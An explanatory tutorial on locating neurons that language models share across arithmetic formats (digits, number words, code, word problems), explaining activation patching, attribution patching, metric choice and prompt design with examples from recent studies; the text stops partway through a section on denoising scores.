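# Finding neurons that a language model shares across input formats, with attribution scores and activation patching

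## What the method looks for and the terms it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal parts. One of its methods looks for the individual units, or neurons, that a language model uses for the same problem in different written formats, such as "2 + 5" and "two plus five". Researchers rank the neurons by their effect on the answer in each format, then compare the rankings. Neurons near the top in every format are candidates for a shared mechanism, and researchers run further experiments to test whether the model depends on them.

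The method is meant to help explain why language models do arithmetic much more accurately in some formats than in others. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in four formats. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits ("44 + 22 ="), 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian, and every model followed that order. These were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, and each was given one solved example in the same format before answering. The figures do not measure the accuracy of the largest commercial systems, which can write out their working first.

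The arithmetic is identical in every format, so something about the wording must cause the errors. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compare two explanations in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* The model may use different neurons for different formats, with those it uses for number words being worse at arithmetic. Or it may use the same neurons for every format, but an awkward format gives them the wrong values. Under the first explanation, the neuron rankings for two formats should have little in common. Under the second, the rankings should largely agree, and copying the neurons' values from a successful run into a failed one should correct the answer. A model could also share some neurons across formats and use others for only one.

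### What a neuron is and where its activation counts

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers or symbols, and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token position. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between positions, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. Each block computes its output from the current vector and adds it to that vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) describe the components as reading from the stream and writing to it, as is usual in the field. Reading means taking the dot product of the stream with a weight vector, and writing means adding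 a vector to the stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a matrix called the unembedding to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

The MLP block is where the neurons are. Leaving out constant terms, its output for an input vector $x$ is a weighted sum:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i h_i\, v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the output vector of neuron $i$. It is learned in training and is the same for every prompt. The number $h_i$ is the neuron's activation, which depends on the input and sets how much of $v_i$ the neuron adds to the stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed reading this sum as a memory, in which a neuron's input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text and $v_i$ is the value stored under that key.

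In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a neuron in layer 24 of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, that activates strongly on subtraction problems whose result is between 150 and 180. Its output vector raises the logits of number tokens in that range. On "226 − 68 =", it slightly raises the logits of 158, the correct answer, and of nearby numbers. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and the correct token gets the highest logit because many neurons each raise it slightly.

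In older models such as GPT-J, the activation is a simple function of one dot product, $h_i = \sigma(x \cdot k_i)$, where $k_i$ is the neuron's input weight vector and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Llama, Gemma and OLMo models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron has a second input vector $g_i$, the gate:

$$h_i = \sigma(x \cdot g_i)\,(x \cdot k_i)$$

In a gated neuron, "the activation" could mean the gate's output, the other dot product or their product. Nikankin and colleagues use the product, because that is the number that multiplies $v_i$. The product can change sign even when the gate's output stays the same. For example, the Swish function used in Llama turns a gate value of 2 into about 1.76. If the other dot product is 3, the activation is about 5.28, and the neuron adds a multiple of its output vector to the stream. If the other dot product is −3, the activation is about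 −5.28, and the neuron subtracts that multiple instead. As Gerstner and Schütze point out, a gated neuron can therefore push the same tokens up in one context and down in another. Naganna and colleagues print the ungated formula although their models are gated, so anyone who repeats the work should record the product.

A neuron has a separate activation at every token position. For a problem such as "226 − 68 =", the last position, the equals sign, matters most because the model computes the logits for the answer from the vector there. Nikankin and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B, a few attention heads (the separate units of an attention block) copy the operands and the operator to this position, and the MLPs of the middle and late layers then raise the logit of the answer. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors could recover the answer with high accuracy only from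 the last position, and only from layer 16 onward. Both running studies of this procedure score neurons only at the last position.

### Changing one activation at a time

A neuron can be highly active on sums without contributing to the answer. Its output may not affect the model's predictions for number tokens, or later layers may cancel it. To test whether the neuron contributes, researchers change its activation and observe the model's output. They need two prompts that differ in a controlled way to do this.

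In this example, the clean prompt is "44 + 22 =", with the answer 66, and the corrupted prompt is "44 − 22 =", with the answer 22. The second prompt is called "corrupted" even though it is a valid problem. A metric reduces the model's output to one number, such as the logit of 66 minus the logit of 22. If the metric were +4 on the clean prompt and −6 on the corrupted one (invented figures), the goal would be to explain the gap of 10.

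Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run with its value from the other run and measures the change in the metric. In their guide, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break the experiment into a clean run, a corrupted run and a patched run. The patch can go in either direction:

- Denoising puts a clean value into the corrupted run. If the metric rises from −6 to −5.5, that one neuron has restored 0.5 of the 10 points.
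- Noising puts a corrupted value into the clean run. If the metric falls from +4 to +3.7, the patch has cost 0.3 points.

The two results can differ much more than in this example. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why with two imaginary components, A and B. If the answer requires both, noising either one breaks it, but denoising A alone does not restore it, because B still has its corrupted value. If either one is enough, denoising A restores the answer, but noising A has no visible effect, because B is still intact. Noising shows which activations are necessary to keep the behaviour, and denoising shows which are sufficient to restore it. De Varda's group builds its scores on denoising and Naganna's on noising, so a high score means something slightly different in each study.

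Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. A neuron that responds to the operand 44 but not to the sign has nearly the same activation in both runs of this pair, so swapping the values changes almost nothing, even if the neuron is useful for arithmetic.

The effect of a single patch also has a name in statistics. Causal mediation analysis studies how much of a treatment's effect passes through some intermediate variable, the mediator. In the standard illustration a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin affects the disease as well. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the idea to language models, with the input text as the treatment and a neuron in the place of the aspirin. They distinguished three quantities, which the arithmetic pair can illustrate if one measures each as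 a plain difference:

- The total effect is the change in the metric when the prompt changes from plus to minus: from +4 to −6, or −10.
- The direct effect is the change when the prompt changes but the neuron keeps its old activation. That is the denoising run seen from the other side: from +4 to −5.5, or −9.5.
- The indirect effect is the change when the prompt stays as it was and only the neuron takes the value it would have had under the new prompt. That is noising: from +4 to +3.7, or −0.3.

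The direct and indirect effects here add up to −9.8, short of the total effect of −10. The sum is guaranteed to be exact only in a linear system, and a transformer is not linear. Vig and colleagues called it surprising that the sum came close in their experiments on gender bias in GPT-2 and related models.

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) applied the indirect effect to arithmetic. They measured it for whole MLP and attention blocks because isolating every neuron is impractical in a model with billions of parameters. Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for each neuron on each prompt pair, so a method that ranks all the neurons needs a first step that takes less compute.

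### The procedure in outline

1. Write clean and corrupted prompts for the same problems in every format, and choose the metric.
2. Score all neurons at once with attribution patching, which estimates each patching effect from the neuron's change in activation and the gradient of the metric.
3. Patch a shortlist of high-scoring neurons one by one, and rank them again by the exact effects.
4. Keep the k highest-ranked neurons for each format, either in every layer or over the whole model. This is the format's top-k set.
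5. Take the intersection of the sets. The neurons that remain are the shared set.
6. Test the result. Compare the overlap with what chance would produce, disable the shared neurons, disable the other neurons around them, and try to repair failed answers with activations from successful ones.

This section uses two 2026 studies of arithmetic as running examples. de Varda and colleagues asked whether a model does better on number words when it uses the same neurons for them as for digits. They tested 13 models from six families (Qwen-3, Llama, Gemma-2, Mistral, OLMo-3 and Phi-4), ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on digits and on number words in English, Spanish and Italian. Naganna and colleagues investigated whether symbolic arithmetic, Python code and word problems use the same neurons, and whether failures in one format come from different neurons or from different activations.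 They used the base models Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B.

Both papers call the neurons they select a "circuit". In the stricter sense, a circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. A list of top-ranked neurons doesn't include the connections between them, so "set" is more accurate.

### Three claims about shared neurons

If two formats' lists of neurons overlap, the model may be doing the same thing in both. Concluding that it is means making three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

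The most modest claim about shared neurons is that the same ones rank high by attribution score in both formats. These rankings are relative, so a top-1% set always contains 1% of the neurons, even if none of them has much effect on the answer.

Naganna and colleagues acknowledge that overlap alone does not show that the model needs these neurons, and they run separate experiments that disable the shared set. Such experiments call for caution, partly because models compensate for damage. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components, which take over part of the work when an experiment disables the component that normally does it. They cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost contribution. A neuron with such a backup looks less important under single-neuron noising than it is in normal operation, so a ranking may place it too low. Neurons with small individual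 effects may also matter a great deal when an experiment removes several hundred of them together.

The strongest claim about shared neurons is that they do the same job in each format. De Varda and colleagues state that their method can measure whether two formats engage the same units, but not what those units compute. An MLP neuron could do different jobs in different formats even though its output vector never changes. Different patterns may activate it, its activation may change sign, and later layers may respond differently to the vector it adds.

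Experiments on attention heads give direct evidence that a component's role can change in this way. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave five models identical statements about which arrows connect the points A, B and C, and changed only the instruction. One version asked whether a path runs from A through B to C, and the other asked whether an arrow leads straight from A to C. They then made a small change to the output of a fixed early head and measured how later heads responded. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the early head's influence on one later head was −0.0145 under the path instruction and 0.00101 under the direct-arrow instruction, so it changed sign and nearly vanished. Its influence on another head more than doubled, from 0.0107 to 0.0238, and a list of important heads would not show either change.

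That experiment, however, changed the task, which is a bigger change than changing the format. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared two styles of prompting for the same task, which is closer to a change of format. On average, the two styles shared 73% of one class of attention heads, and the shared heads produced the same outputs in both. Heads that served more than one task often produced different outputs for each. Reuse across formats may therefore be better evidence than reuse across tasks that a component does the same job each time, though this finding is about heads and may not hold for neurons.

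A small overlap between two formats' lists of neurons also doesn't rule out a shared computation, because different neurons may carry it out in each format. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a similar case with attention heads. It studies how models track which objects are in which boxes, and compares the heads that matter when a text describes a box's contents with those that matter when it reports putting something in. In one group of heads, the two operations had almost none in common. Yet when the researchers patched that group's activations from one operation into the other, the model still tended to name the right objects, which suggests that the separate heads served a similar function.

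## Building matched prompts and choosing what to measure

The procedure starts with two choices that limit everything after them: how the corrupted prompt differs from the clean one, and which number to read from the model's output. Both appear in the definition of a patching effect in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability. For a component $S$ and a prompt $x$, the effect is

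$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]}))$$

Here $f$ is the model, $M$ is the metric and $\tilde h_S$ is the replacement activation, which usually comes from a run on the corrupted prompt. If the replacement equals the original activation, the effect is zero, so patching detects only differences between the two prompts.

### What each contrast can reveal

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the first choice with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark. If the activations come from an Italian version of the sentence instead, patching locates the components that respond to the language. It may miss the components that retrieve the fact, because the model may retrieve it the same way in both languages.

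The choice of which words to change can greatly affect which components activation patching finds. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Earlier research had identified three attention heads that copy the right name to the output. Zhang and Nanda missed most of these heads when they changed the second "John", but found all three in almost every variant of the experiment when they changed the two names in the opening clause.

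For arithmetic, researchers can change a number or the operator. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, changed one operand, so that "86 + 15" became "86 + 16". They wanted to know whether language models use separate neurons for language and for formal, physical and social reasoning, and arithmetic supplied nine of their 46 tasks. De Varda and colleagues replaced every plus with a minus and every minus with a plus. The two contrasts expose different neurons:

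| What the neuron responds to | Changing an operand | Flipping the sign |
|---|---|---|
| The value of the changed operand | Found | Missed |
| The operator alone | Missed | Found |
| The rough size of the result | Found if the change is large enough | Usually found |
| Whether the result is odd or even | Found if the operand changes by an odd amount (addition and subtraction) | Missed |
| The fact that a number should come next | Missed | Missed |

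The odd-or-even row holds because the results of $a + b$ and $a - b$ differ by $2b$, so flipping the sign never changes whether the answer is odd or even. Nikankin and colleagues described arithmetic neurons that respond to remainders, and a neuron that responds only to parity (the remainder after dividing by 2) would score zero in every sign-flipped pair. Changing an operand by 1 does change parity, but it can miss neurons that respond to a range of results. If the result moves from 160 to 161, the activation of a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 may barely change.

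The better contrast depends on the purpose. The sign flip suits a study of addition and subtraction, while an operand change also works for multiplication and division. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small, specific changes for exploring a model and a wide range of changes for confirming a finding. A study of shared neurons could use both contrasts and report how much the ranking differs between them.

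Some earlier studies produced the corrupted run by adding random noise to the model's representation of the key words. Zhang and Nanda found that this can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the missing information. On clean prompts, the name-copying heads gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. With noise, their attention was split more evenly between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* recommends replacing a word with a similar one wherever possible, which keeps the prompt close to the kind of text the model was trained on.

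### Keeping the contrast the same in every format

If the paired digit prompts differ in the operator but the paired word prompts differ in an operand, the two lists will contain different neurons even if the model treats both formats alike. De Varda's group avoids this by generating each problem with a sign-flipped version, then writing both in all four formats.

Han and colleagues' examples show how a mismatch can arise. In digits, "132 − 129" becomes "130 − 129", changing the result from 3 to 1. In words, "one hundred and sixteen plus six hundred and ninety-five" becomes "two hundred and sixteen plus six hundred and ninety-five", changing the result from 811 to 911. The first pair favours neurons that respond to the last digit, while the second favours neurons that respond to size. Their three-operand examples match better (577 becomes 574 in digits, and 514 becomes 516 in words), and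 a few examples can't show what the thousand pairs in each task look like. To be safe, researchers can draw each change once and use it in every format.

Word problems are harder to match. Turning addition into subtraction requires changing a story about buying 22 apples into one about giving 22 away, while in Python it requires changing only one symbol. The word-problem list could then include neurons that respond to the difference between buying and giving. Changing an operand avoids this because the story stays the same.

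Even a well-matched contrast may give different lists of neurons for different formats, because some formats use rarer tokens. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested five small Pythia models on a single task, copying a token that had appeared earlier in a sequence, and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The search algorithm found different circuits for common and rare tokens, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. Yet in every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests were capable of finding a difference, since they found one in small models trained to use two separate rules.

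Italian number words are probably rarer in training data than digits, which might explain some of the difference between those two lists. The evidence is indirect, however, because Bayat Makou and colleagues compared connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and individual neurons may behave differently.

### Tokens, positions and layers

The two prompts in a pair should contain the same number of tokens. Otherwise, everything after the change moves to a new position, and a difference in activation may reflect the position rather than the arithmetic. Both Han's group and de Varda's group discard pairs of unequal length. Changing 132 to 130 keeps the length the same in digits, but in words it shortens "thirty-two" to "thirty". If each format loses different pairs, the lists will come from different problems unless the researchers keep only the problems that remain in every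 format.

The number of tokens in the answer also matters. Naganna and colleagues chose Llama-3 models because their tokenizers represent every integer from 0 to 999 as a single token, so the logits at one position determine the whole answer. Keeping answers within this range limits the choice of problems, and only 2,520 multiplication problems met the limit. Division produced about 96 different answers in symbolic form and about 163 in code, and the researchers advise caution about their division results.

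"Sixty-six" usually takes several tokens, and the logits at the end of the prompt determine only the first. De Varda's group therefore adds up the log-probabilities of all the answer's tokens, giving the model the answer's earlier tokens before each prediction. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) also extends attribution patching to answers of several tokens. But de Varda's group scores neurons only at the last position of the prompt, so neurons that help produce "six" after "sixty" get no score for that later step. In a model that treats 66 as one token, the list of neurons for digits therefore covers the computation of the whole answer, while the list for number words covers only part of it.

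Naganna's group limits the search further, to the later layers. To choose the layers, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the answer from the residual stream. For each model and format, they used roughly 9,000 to 10,000 correctly solved prompts and kept a fifth for testing. They defined the onset as the first layer where a probe's accuracy passes 50%. The onset was layer 19 in Llama-3-8B, layer 18 in Llama-3.2-3B and layer 14 in Llama-3.2-1B, and in each model it was the same for symbols, code and word problems.

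For Llama-3-8B, the group then analysed neurons from layer 16 onward, which includes some layers where the answer is still forming. The cutoff can't be the same for every model, since Llama-3.2-1B has only 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15. A common onset makes it reasonable to compare the same layers across formats, but it doesn't show that the model computes the answer the same way in each format, because a probe detects only that the information is present.

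These restrictions leave out much of what could differ between formats. To solve "forty-four plus twenty-two", a model has to work out which quantities the words stand for, and it does some of this at earlier positions. Neither study scores neurons at those positions, or the attention heads that carry the operands to the last position. The layer cutoff may exclude still more. Han and colleagues, who also scored only the last position, found that the neurons for language tasks, unlike those for reasoning, had a substantial presence in early layers. If the neurons that handle wording are mostly in early layers, starting at layer 16 removes many of the neurons most likely to differ between formats. The overlap that Naganna's group reports is therefore evidence about the late MLP layers. De Varda's group scores every layer, so the two studies' overlaps are not directly comparable.

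### Choosing the metric

The answers to "44 + 22" and "44 − 22" are 66 and 22. Their logit difference equals the difference between their log-probabilities, because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from both. A neuron that raises the logits of all numbers equally doesn't change the logit difference, which makes this metric useful for finding neurons that favour one answer over the other. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most, and Han's group uses it.

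The logit difference can still mislead. In a denoising experiment, the model starts out strongly favouring 22, so a patch that merely disrupts the model may raise the difference by lowering the logit of 22, without supporting 66. Looking at the two logits separately exposes such cases.

The log-probability of the right answer is a simpler metric, but it hardly changes once the model is confident. Raising the answer's probability from 99% to 99.9% adds only about 0.009 to its log-probability, while the logit difference from a single competitor would rise by about 2.3. The log-probability also rises for any neuron that raises the logits of numbers in general, since that takes probability away from other words.

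How much a patch changes an answer's probability depends heavily on the starting probability. Adding 2 to the answer's logit raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 0.1% to only about 0.7%. Probability also can't fall below zero, so measuring it can miss neurons or heads that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda found such a case in GPT-2 small, where the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so a patch could lower that average by at most 0.03. Patching one head known to suppress the right name lowered it by 0.022, which was too little to meet their detection threshold, although they did detect the head when they measured logit difference instead.

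Naganna and colleagues use a metric based on relative changes in probability, which they take from Stolfo's and Nikankin's groups:

$$\text{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} - 1\right) + \left(\frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)} - 1\right)\right]$$

$P$ is a probability before the patch, and $P^*$ is the same probability after it. The right answer to the clean prompt is $r$, and the answer to the corrupted prompt is $r'$. A neuron gets a high score if patching it makes $r'$ more likely or $r$ less likely.

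The two terms can differ greatly in size. Suppose a patch raises the wrong answer's probability from 0.000001 to 0.0001. The model is still very unlikely to give that answer, but the first term is 0.0001 / 0.000001 − 1 = 99. If the patch also halves the probability of the right answer, from 0.8 to 0.4, the second term is only 1. The total score is 50, almost all of it from the first term. On a logarithmic scale, the same two changes are 4.6 and 0.7.

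One such prompt can distort a ranking. If a neuron has this effect on the wrong answer in one prompt out of 100 and no effect in the other 99, its average score is 0.495. Another neuron that halves the probability of the right answer in all 100 prompts, without changing the probability of the wrong answer, averages 0.5. The two neurons are almost equally important by this metric.

The problem disappears when the changes are small. Each term then nearly equals the change in a log-probability, so the score is about half the fall in the logit difference. Attribution patching uses only the metric's slope at the unpatched run, where this relation is exact. In the first stage of Naganna's procedure, the metric therefore gives each prompt the same scores as half the logit difference would, apart from the sign. The instability can arise only in the second stage, where the researchers patch neurons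 one by one and average the exact effects. Most single neurons shift the answer only slightly, so the instability may not affect the final ranking much. Ranking the neurons again by logit difference would be an easy way to check.

### A metric for models that are mostly wrong

All of these metrics need a right answer to measure, and the typical model in de Varda's study rarely gave one in Italian. A metric based on the right answers would look for neurons that favour answers the model almost never gives. De Varda and colleagues use the model's own answers instead. Let $x$ be the original prompt, $x'$ its sign-flipped version, and $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$ the answers that the model gives to each. For any input $z$, the model's preference for the first answer is

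$$m(z) = \log P(\hat y \mid z) - \log P(\hat y' \mid z)$$

The researchers rescale it to 0 on the sign-flipped prompt and 1 on the original:

$$M(z) = \frac{m(z) - m(x')}{m(x) - m(x')}$$

Suppose a model answers "44 + 22" in Italian with 64 and "44 − 22" with 24. Both answers are wrong, but the model does change its answer with the operator. If its preference for 64 over 24 is 3 on the plus prompt and −5 on the minus prompt (invented figures), the range is 8. A patch that raises the preference on the minus prompt from −5 to −4.6 restores 0.05 of that range (0.4 / 8).

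Rescaling lets the researchers average over problems and compare formats, but it gives extra weight to problems where the model is unsure. If the preference moves only from −0.1 to 0.1 between the prompts, the same shift of 0.4 scores 2, which is 40 times as much. Formats in which the model does badly probably contain more of these problems. The researchers also have to discard a pair if the model gives the same answer to both prompts, because there is then no preference to measure. If the model ignored the operator in many Italian problems, they would have to drop those problems from the Italian list.

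When the model gets a problem wrong, the neurons that score highest on this metric are the ones that drive its choice between two answers, at least one of which is wrong. These may not be neurons that help it do arithmetic.

### Keeping only the correct answers

Many studies avoid this difficulty by using only problems that the model solves. Naganna's group does so in every format. Han's group keeps a pair only if the model answers both prompts correctly, and requires the model to do so for at least 60% of the pairs in each task. Filtering removes guesses and errors, which makes it easier to find the neurons that contribute to correct answers.

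Filtering for correct answers also limits the conclusion. A shared set found this way shows that the same neurons matter in several formats when the model succeeds, but not that the model uses them when it fails, so Naganna and colleagues run a separate experiment on failures. The filter can also select different problems in each format. Llama-3.2-1B solved 21.0% of the multiplication problems in symbolic form and 73.3% in code. The problems it solved in symbolic form are likely to be easier on average, so a difference between the neuron lists could come from difficulty as well as format.

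In de Varda's main analysis, Llama-3.1-8B gets about 97% of the digit problems right but only 17% to 38% of the problems in words. Without the filter, if the neurons listed for digit problems differ from those listed for Italian problems, the cause could be either the Italian wording or the model's errors.

De Varda's group tested how much this matters. From 20,000 new problems, the researchers drew 1,600 that Llama-3.1-8B solved and 400 that it failed, separately for each format. They then built three sets of neurons from the digit problems, using the solved ones, the failed ones or all 2,000. For every problem in words, they added up the attribution scores of the neurons in each set and calculated how well this total correlated with whether the model got the problem right:

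| Digit problems used to build the set | Correlation in English | Correlation in Spanish | Correlation in Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| The 1,600 solved | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| The 400 failed | −0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Leaving 20% of failures in the sample made no visible difference, so a strict filter seems unnecessary when the model is right most of the time. The neurons selected from failed problems were nearly useless for predicting success, which suggests that the model's errors involve other neurons. But that set came from a quarter as many problems, so its ranking was probably noisier, which could also explain the result. Comparing 400 solved problems with 400 failed ones would separate the two explanations. The test also did not cover samples where the model is mostly wrong, as it is for the number words in the main analysis.

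The same balanced samples, with accuracy fixed at 80%, gave clearer evidence about formats. Sets from digits, English, Spanish and Italian each predicted success in all four formats, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.53. Any of the four formats can therefore supply a predictive set, but digits are the practical choice because the model solves enough of the problems written in digits.

### Separate prompts for finding and testing

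Researchers need separate prompts for choosing neurons and testing them, since effects look larger on the prompts that produced the ranking. For each operator and format, Naganna's group scores neurons on 100 solved prompts and disables them on 100 others. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) study how protein models recognise repeated sequences, using 500 examples for the search and 500 for evaluation. They repeat the process five times with different samples and interpret only the neurons that the search selects consistently.

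Benchmarks can also fix the pairs in advance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a benchmark that assigns a corrupted input to each training, validation and test example, so that competing methods are tested on the same pairs.

In arithmetic, different prompts may still have too much in common. If "44 + 22" is used to select neurons and "44 + 23" to test them, a neuron that responds to the number 44 may do well on both without contributing to addition in general. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models close brackets in code, addresses a similar risk by keeping the three-digit numbers in its additional search prompts out of the test prompts. With several formats, the same problem should not appear in both groups, even if it is written differently. For example, if "44 + 22" is used for selection, "forty-four plus twenty-two" should not be used for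 testing.

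## Scoring every neuron with attribution patching

With matched prompts and a metric, a researcher could patch every neuron in turn, but the number of runs makes this impractical. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in all. Patching each one at the last position on 100 prompt pairs would take almost 46 million runs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single prompt of 1,024 tokens has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B.

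Attribution patching estimates all of these effects with three passes through the model per prompt pair. Nanda introduced the name in *Attribution Patching*, a blog post about a project from his time at Anthropic. Later papers date the post to 2022 or 2023. Kramár and colleagues point to earlier studies, from 2016 and 2017, that used similar approximations to decide which parts of a neural network to delete. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the method to the connections between components. Overall, it was better than an earlier algorithm built on exact patching at recovering circuits that researchers had traced by hand. The method is still widely used, and Han and colleagues cite its near-top results on a 2025 benchmark of interpretability methods.

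### From a patch to a slope

For one neuron on the clean prompt, let $M(a)$ be the metric after setting the neuron's activation to $a$ and running the rest of the model as usual. If $a$ is the neuron's clean activation, $a_{\text{clean}}$, nothing changes. The noising patch sets $a$ to the corrupted activation, $a_{\text{corr}}$, and its exact effect is $M(a_{\text{corr}}) - M(a_{\text{clean}})$.

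A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a curve near a point by the straight line that touches it there:

$$M(a_{\text{corr}}) \approx M(a_{\text{clean}}) + (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}})\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}}$$

Subtracting $M(a_{\text{clean}})$ from both sides leaves an estimate of the patching effect, which is the attribution score:

$$\text{score} = (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}})\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}}$$

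The second factor, the gradient, is the rate at which the metric changes as the activation changes. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient on the clean run is 0.4. The patch lowers the activation by 2.5, and each unit of activation changes the metric by about 0.4, so the estimated effect is −2.5 × 0.4 = −1.0. If the metric was +4 before the patch, it should be about +3 afterwards. The estimate is exact only if the metric changes linearly between the two activations, and the next section covers cases where it doesn't.

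The gradient has a concrete meaning for an MLP neuron. Raising neuron $i$'s activation by 1 adds one more copy of its output vector $v_i$ to the block's output. If $g$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to that output, then

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial h_i} = v_i \cdot g$$

A neuron therefore has a large gradient if its output vector points in a direction that strongly raises or lowers the metric, directly through the unembedding or indirectly through later layers.

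A neuron gets a score only if both factors differ from zero, as these invented cases illustrate:

| Neuron | Clean activation | Corrupted activation | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| B | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| C | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| D | 0.2 | −1.0 | 1.5 | −1.8 |

Neuron B responds strongly to the difference between the prompts but doesn't affect the metric. In Han and colleagues' grammar example, many neurons may respond differently to "key" and "keys" without affecting whether the model continues with "is" or "are". Neuron C does affect the metric, but its activation is the same in both runs, so exchanging the two values changes nothing.

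Ranking the neurons by the size of their clean activation would put C first, B second and D last, although D has the largest estimated effect. Such a ranking shows which neurons are active during arithmetic, but not how changing their activations would affect the answer. Activations also aren't directly comparable across neurons, because an activation of 8 adds very little to the stream if the neuron's output vector is short. Ranking by the difference between the two activations would remove C but put B at the top.

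Han and colleagues describe earlier work that selected neurons with a "localizer", a method borrowed from brain imaging that contrasts two kinds of input. The selected neurons mattered for language tasks, but the results for reasoning were mixed. These mixed results are a reason to include the gradient, though they don't prove that activation-based selection fails for arithmetic.

### Why three passes are enough

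Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give the activations of all the neurons. The gradients come from a backward pass, which is also used to train models. It starts at the metric and goes back through the layers, using the chain rule to calculate how much the metric depends on each layer's output. Each step reuses the result from the layer above, so one pass produces the vector $g$ for every MLP block. A dot product for each neuron then gives that neuron's gradient. Syed and colleagues note that an ordinary backward pass in the PyTorch library already computes everything the method needs.

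For 100 prompt pairs, this takes 200 forward passes and 100 backward passes. Answers of several tokens need a few more runs per problem, because the model has to process each answer separately to find, for example, the probabilities of "sixty-six" and "twenty-two" after the same prompt. In both cases, the number of runs doesn't depend on how many neurons the model has.

The metric must be a single number with a nonzero gradient on the unpatched run, where the researcher computes the gradient. Syed and colleagues warn against Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. The divergence is never negative and equals zero when nothing has changed, so it is at its minimum on the unpatched run. Its gradient there is zero, which would give every neuron a score of zero. The relative-probability metric that Naganna and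 colleagues use is also zero on the unpatched run, but it can rise or fall from there, so its gradient is nonzero.

In pseudocode, the noising version for one format and single-token answers is:

```
for each prompt pair:
    run the model on the corrupted prompt
    a_corr  = input to every down-projection, last position
    run the model on the clean prompt, tracking gradients
    a_clean = input to every down-projection, last position
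    M = logit(clean answer) - logit(corrupted answer)
    grad = gradient of M with respect to a_clean
    save (a_corr - a_clean) * grad     # one score per neuron
average each neuron's saved scores over the pairs
sort the neurons, most negative first
```

The down-projection is the last weight matrix in an MLP block, and it contains the neurons' output vectors. Han's group reads the activations $h_i$ at its input. Reading them earlier, before the nonlinear function, would make the estimates worse. Kramár and colleagues explain that the choice doesn't affect an exact patch, but that the metric is closer to a linear function of the activation after the nonlinearity.

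The sorting order in the last line is easy to get wrong. Noising a neuron that supports the clean answer lowers this metric, so the most helpful neurons have the most negative scores. Selecting the highest scores would pick out the neurons that work against the answer.

### Which run supplies the gradient

Naganna's group takes the gradient on the clean run, which estimates noising. De Varda's group takes it on the corrupted run and subtracts the activations in the opposite order, which estimates denoising:

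$$\text{score}_{\text{denoise}} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a = a_{\text{corr}}}$$

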